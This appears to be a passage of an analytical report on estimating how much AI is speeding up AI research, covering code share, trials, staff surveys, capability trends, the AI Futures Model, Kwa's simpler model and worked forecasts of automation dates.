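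The cause of the acceleration affects what to expect next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. In an earlier version, Davidson argued that a speed-up of about 2x from extra labour, achieved before computing power ran short, rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck. That inference fails if reinforcement learning, rather than extra labour, caused most of the acceleration. Davidson concedes that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, and argues that sceptics about AI's role should then raise their estimate of how much progress a given amount of effort produces.

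### What would separate AI's contribution from more chips

Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart with training computing power on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which would be the most useful single addition. If the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI's progress would have come from using more computing power. If they lay below that curve, they would have reached a lower loss with the same computing power, and the horizontal gap between the curves would measure the gain in software efficiency.

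Even that gain might not come from new research. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that had known the method for years would see a burst of software progress when it moved to bigger runs, without any new discovery by humans or AI. Davidson thinks this distorts the companies' own figures only slightly, because they probably measure efficiency every few months, and scale changes little in that time. It could distort an outsider's estimate much more if that estimate relies on only a few released models.

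A laboratory could also trace each improvement to its source. Suppose ten changes to a training recipe together make it three times as efficient, and records show that agents proposed three of them, which together account for a factor of 1.3. The agents' ideas then supplied 24% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This figure would leave out the agents' help with the other seven changes, and people might have found the same three ideas a month later. It would still be more relevant than code share, because a one-line change that improves training would count for more than a thousand lines of plotting code.

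Estimates of AI's effect also need to account for growth in staff and in the computing power used for experiments. A laboratory that doubled both over the period should have progressed faster even without AI, and a forecaster who ignores this growth will credit AI with progress that came from the added staff and computing power.

Outsiders have only indirect signs of whether AI progress has sped up. Todd looks at benchmark trends, AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. When he wrote, that price might have been trending up, and he judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. But the price of computing power also rises when more customers use AI, and a company's revenue can jump because it is overtaking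 a competitor, as Todd says of Anthropic.

### How long a lag to expect

A better coding agent can't improve the next model straight away. Suppose staff take one to three months to adopt a new agent, two to six months to turn the extra work into tested improvements, three to four months to run a large pretraining job, and one to three months to finish and test the model. The effect would then appear in a released model seven to 16 months after the agent became available inside the laboratory. Only the pretraining time is supported by an outside estimate, but dprkay also expects a reasonably long delay.

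Counting back from OpenAI's break in February 2026, the agents that could have caused it were those available between October 2024 and July 2025. METR's first trial tested tools from that period, and experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. OpenAI's staff had their own models and did a different kind of work, but those tools are unlikely to have caused a sevenfold change. The timing makes computing power and the backlog more likely explanations.

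Reinforcement learning could respond sooner, because a laboratory can train an existing model further without repeating pretraining. An agent that writes better practice tasks might affect a release within two or three months. If AI is speeding up research, the capability indices could therefore show it before the loss does. Anthropic's break in late 2025 is still early for this explanation, since the company's engineers were only beginning to rely on agents then. A further steepening during 2026 would fit the explanation better.

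The lag limits what the October finding can show about Google DeepMind. If staff had already adopted the tools, the remaining steps take six to 13 months, so a model released in October 2026 reflects how people worked between September 2025 and April 2026. At the end of that period, only about 44% of code changes had heavy AI involvement. The share reached 91% in September 2026, and any effect of that should appear between March and October 2027. On the same assumptions, the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by the spring of 2026, should appear in Anthropic's models between late 2026 and the summer of 2027.

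## Decide what each measure may feed into a forecast

Forecasters usually turn figures like these into dates by modelling the feedback loop between AI and AI research. A figure that is a good guide to one quantity in such a model can be a poor guide to another, so a forecaster has to know what the quantities are.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model tracks two skills. Better coding lets a laboratory run its experiments sooner. Research taste, the group's name for judgement, covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, so it raises the value of each experiment. In simplified form, the main equations are

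X = [w·K^r + (1 − w)·G^r]^(1/r)

R = T·X

dS/dt = R·S^(1 − β)

X is the rate at which a laboratory completes experiments. It depends on K, the computing power for experiments, and G, the combined coding labour of people and AI. T is research taste, R is total research effort, S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast S improves. S multiplied by the computing power for training gives effective computing power, which determines how well the next AI codes and judges. That AI raises G and T, and the loop starts again.

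The exponent r describes how well coding labour can substitute for chips. The group's central value is −0.15, which makes coding labour and chips imperfect substitutes. If the two have equal weight (w = 0.5), four times as much coding labour on the same chips completes 1.9 times as many experiments, and a thousand times as much completes only 13 times as many.

β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a β of 0.65, every doubling of software efficiency means the laboratory needs about 1.6 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

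The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the best human researchers with no AI. After that, progress can keep accelerating if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In other simulations, the acceleration fades until the laboratory gets more chips.

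The group originally estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing what horizon would be long enough. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, got a median of late 2030 from it. He moved the date to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### A simpler model with eight parameters

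Thomas Kwa of METR found that one setting in the AI Futures Model, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which drops time horizons and reduces 33 parameters to eight:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

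f = 1 / (1 + (C·S / E)^(−v))

Here f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the gain in labour is 1/(1 − f). For example, if AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a gain of 1.33x to 2x. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power each contribute.

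The second equation links better AI to more automation. E is the effective computing power at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises beyond that. If 1/v is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2, effective computing power must grow 20-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%, and almost a millionfold to take it to 99%. In Kwa's model, at the start of 2026, software efficiency grows 5x a year and computing power 2.6x, so effective computing power grows 13x a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase would take about five and a half years.

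As automation increases, it speeds up software progress, but improvements get harder to find and growth in computing power slows after 2029. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends most on β and v. It depends much less on how research divides between labour and computing power, because both inputs grow quickly.

Kwa made the model conservative on purpose by assuming that AI never automates every task and that research taste isn't a separate skill that could accelerate by itself. But he calls the parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise. He also couldn't test the model against the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for the date it predicts.

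### What the models predict now

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred another way to date the Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, assuming that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

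Several of the measures are used directly in this calculation. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04x from METR's second trial as something like a lower bound, and weighed it against the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate of 1.7x by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The formula gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2x, which is close to the result for METR's returning developers, and September 2027 if it is 4x. Choosing between the trial and the survey moves the date by about 20 months.

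The doubling time matters as much as the level of uplift. Uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo then chose five. The surveys may be a better guide to the doubling time than to the level, because the doubling time would still be right if staff always exaggerated the gain by the same factor.

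After the methods were combined, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

METR's October assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that by November. When they reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately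 slows AI development.

Most of that change depends on one estimate for one company, and most of the evidence behind it isn't public. Lorica reports that the acceleration falls from 2x to 1.4x when METR includes other laboratories' models. Filtering on 1.7x removes every simulation in which AI has a smaller effect, so the February date doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The shift is still large compared with earlier expectations. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

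### Which quantity each measure can set

| Measure | What it can inform in a model | Usual false inference |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | How widely staff use AI, and whether typing still limits the work | AI writes 80% of the code, so it does 80% of the research |
| Time horizon | Which tasks people can delegate | AI with a 12-hour horizon can do any day's work |
| Randomised trial | Speed-up for the stated people, tasks and tools | The same speed-up applies to a laboratory's staff today |
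| Telemetry | Trends in adoption and output | Twice as many commits means twice as much research |
| Staff survey | A rough, probably high, estimate of the gain in labour | 4x output means 4x faster AI progress |
| Capability trend | The pace of the whole process, as a test of the other measures | A bend proves that AI caused it, or a straight line that AI did nothing |

Neither model has a variable for the code share. The closest is G, coding labour, but G also depends on how much time people spend prompting and checking. When the share is near its ceiling, hardly anybody is waiting for code to be typed, so a forecaster who sees it rise from 90% to 95% should expect almost no further gain from faster typing.

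Time horizons help estimate f, the fraction of automated tasks, if the forecaster knows the laboratory's mix of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind of work and four to six hours on the second, so a forecaster can't estimate f from a single horizon if the laboratory does both.

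Kwa suggests estimating today's f from trials, staff estimates, or logs of real work with a coding agent that are scored for difficulty and success. Estimating v, the speed of automation, requires measurements over time, such as the same trial repeated over several years or a list of what a laboratory automates each year. Comparisons between older and newer models would also help. METR's fixed-task pilot, in which people worked 1.8x as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, is a small example.

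The capability trend is the only measure in the table that covers the whole loop, but it can't show what caused a change. For example, the acceleration Epoch AI found coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more computing power for running them.

### From company figures to a range

Suppose a lab reports that AI writes 80% of its merged code and that its staff estimate a 4x gain in output, while its capability index stays on its old trend. The first two figures resemble Anthropic's in spring 2026, and the index trend resembles Google DeepMind's in October.

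An 80% AI code share implies a 5x speed-up, or 1/(1 − 0.8), only if researchers do nothing but write code and the AI's share takes them no time. If writing code takes a fraction c of their time, the speed-up is only 1/(1 − 0.8c), even if the AI's share is instant. This is 1.1x at the 11% of the week that Microsoft's developers spent on coding, and 1.67x if researchers spend half their time on it. In the Redwood Research assessment of Amodei's prediction, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than 2x as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

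The amount of code gives a better estimate of research speed-up than the share written by AI. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report of 8x as much merged code per person. If code and other work contribute to research in proportion to the time researchers used to spend on them, and AI speeds up only the code, research speeds up by a factor of 8^c, where c is the share of time researchers used to spend on code. Kwa guesses that c is 0.5, which gives 2.83x.

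This estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers stop coding once they have enough code, so 8x as much code implies that AI makes each coding hour about 23 times as productive. They would then spend only 17% of their time on code and gain 2.75x overall. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend 95% of their time on it, each coding hour would be 4.2 times as productive, and they would gain 3.07x overall.

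The weak point is c, since the gain is 1.87x if c is 0.3 but 1.26x if c is 0.11. AI may also write longer code for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many lines, Kwa's estimate for code of mixed importance falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His overall central estimate is about 2.5x.

The low case below uses 1.7x for the gain in research labour, which fits both Greenblatt's private estimate and the code-share calculation that assumes half of the time is spent coding. The middle case uses Kwa's 2.5x, and the high case uses the staff's 4x without adjustment.

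Experiments also need chips. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of R&D is roughly labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Kwa's simplified model gives labour a weight of 0.12 to 0.35. Greenblatt's weight applies when every researcher gets faster, and the lower range applies when more workers are added, because they get in each other's way and need to coordinate. A staff survey about "output" alone doesn't show whether AI has made researchers faster or has had the effect of adding workers, so the weight has to be a range too.

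Better software accounts for only part of AI progress. Software improves 5x a year and computing power grows 2.6x, so software contributes 63% of the growth in effective computing power on a logarithmic scale. If software progress speeds up by a factor of s, overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 1 + 0.63(s − 1).

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research labour | 1.7x | 2.5x | 4x |
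| Weight of labour in software research | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Speed-up of software progress | 1.14x | 1.44x | 2.14x |
| Speed-up of AI progress overall | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| The same, if chips never limited research | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.9x |

Limited computing power lowers the high case from 2.9x to 1.7x. It also explains how staff could report 4x while the system card for Mythos Preview put AI's effect well short of doubling the pace of progress. Researchers may have become far more productive while the supply of chips for their experiments grew no faster than before.

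The unchanged capability index narrows the range further. On an index like the one in the earlier example, a 1.7x speed-up would be noticeable after about seven months and a 1.4x speed-up after a year, but a 1.3x speed-up could easily go unnoticed for a year. So the index rules out the high case, unless the speed-up began recently.

It may well have done, because better tools take a long time to show up in a released model. A reasonable forecast is 1.0x to 1.4x for models already released and 1.1x to 1.7x for research under way, with about 1.3x most likely.

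METR found that Anthropic's trend did accelerate, to about 2x, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x, the same as the high case in the table.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's finding. Doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, and Cotra uses 4x to 9x to allow for uncertainty. Sustaining the faster pace for several months requires still more labour, because the easy improvements run out sooner. Cotra therefore suggests a gain of about 10x today, and notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report about 12x.

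The agreement depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With Greenblatt's 0.55, a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress requires a labour gain of about 4x, before allowing for harder improvements. With a weight of 0.25, it requires 20x. If the lower weight is right, either Anthropic's researchers have become extraordinarily fast or AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Large-scale reinforcement learning is the obvious other possible cause.

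### Whether incremental work is enough

Anthropic makes the strongest case that automation will be fast. Paradigm-changing ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is now very good at this work. If so, AI doesn't need great judgement to speed up most of the research that moves the frontier. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, each person could steer far more work than before, which alone implies compounding gains.

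The last step is weaker than the rest. If people spend all their time on the 5% of the work that sets directions, Amdahl's law allows at most a 20x gain in labour, which is very large but can't grow further unless the 5% shrinks. Anthropic also says that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. This claim supports the case for automation, but it is also the best argument that chips will limit progress.

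It is also unclear how far the trial-and-error loop extends. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, Claude's agents tried to raise a score that people had defined, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Incremental work on a small, well-scored problem is easy to automate. Testing which small results hold at full scale is also incremental work, but each attempt takes far more computing power.

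The case for slow automation is that Anthropic has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, so producing more of them adds little. Choosing well among them becomes the scarce skill, and Claude is still weak at it. The supply of chips also limits how many of the chosen ideas anyone can test. With a labour weight of 0.25, even a 10x gain in labour speeds up software progress by only 1.8x.

But the supply of chips is growing. Kwa points out that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input by about 1.6x a year at Greenblatt's weights. If computing power grew 8x in two years while researchers became 3.5x as productive, research input would rise about fivefold. Much of that growth would have happened without AI, so a forecaster shouldn't credit it to automation, but it does weaken the claim that a shortage of chips will stop progress. Laboratories with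 plentiful labour can also move towards research that needs fewer chips. Anthropic's test of next research steps suggests that judgement is improving too, though the test is narrow.

For the next year or so, the evidence favours fast forecasts more than slow ones. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over that period. Limits on chips justify reducing a 4x gain in labour to a 1.7x gain in progress, as in the table, but not forecasting no gain at all. Over five years, the outcome depends on β and on how fast judgement improves, and neither has been measured well.

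### Disclosures that would make company figures usable

Much of the uncertainty in the worked forecast comes from numbers the companies already have. The most useful would be how researchers spent their time before and after adopting agents. Kwa's estimate ranges from 1.26x to 2.83x depending only on the share of time previously spent coding, and a company could narrow that range with one internal survey. It could also check how many more lines of code AI writes than people do for the same task.

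A staff estimate needs to come with the exact wording of the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question, how long people spent answering it, and what leaders such as Jared Kaplan think the true figure is. The leaders' figure matters because if a company publishes 4x and then says it expects the truth to be lower, forecasters have to guess how much lower. METR also criticised an earlier survey for its framing and coarse questions. A better survey would ask the same people every few months, and ask separately about speed and value, as METR did in its own survey of technical workers.

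A central estimate with a range is more useful in a forecast than a statement that a company hasn't crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could have taken to mean anything from 1.2x to 1.9x. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

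A capability trend is hard to interpret without figures for the growth in staff, training runs and computing power for experiments. Companies could publish these inputs as multiples of their January 2025 levels, which would show how fast each grew without revealing to competitors how many chips or people they have.
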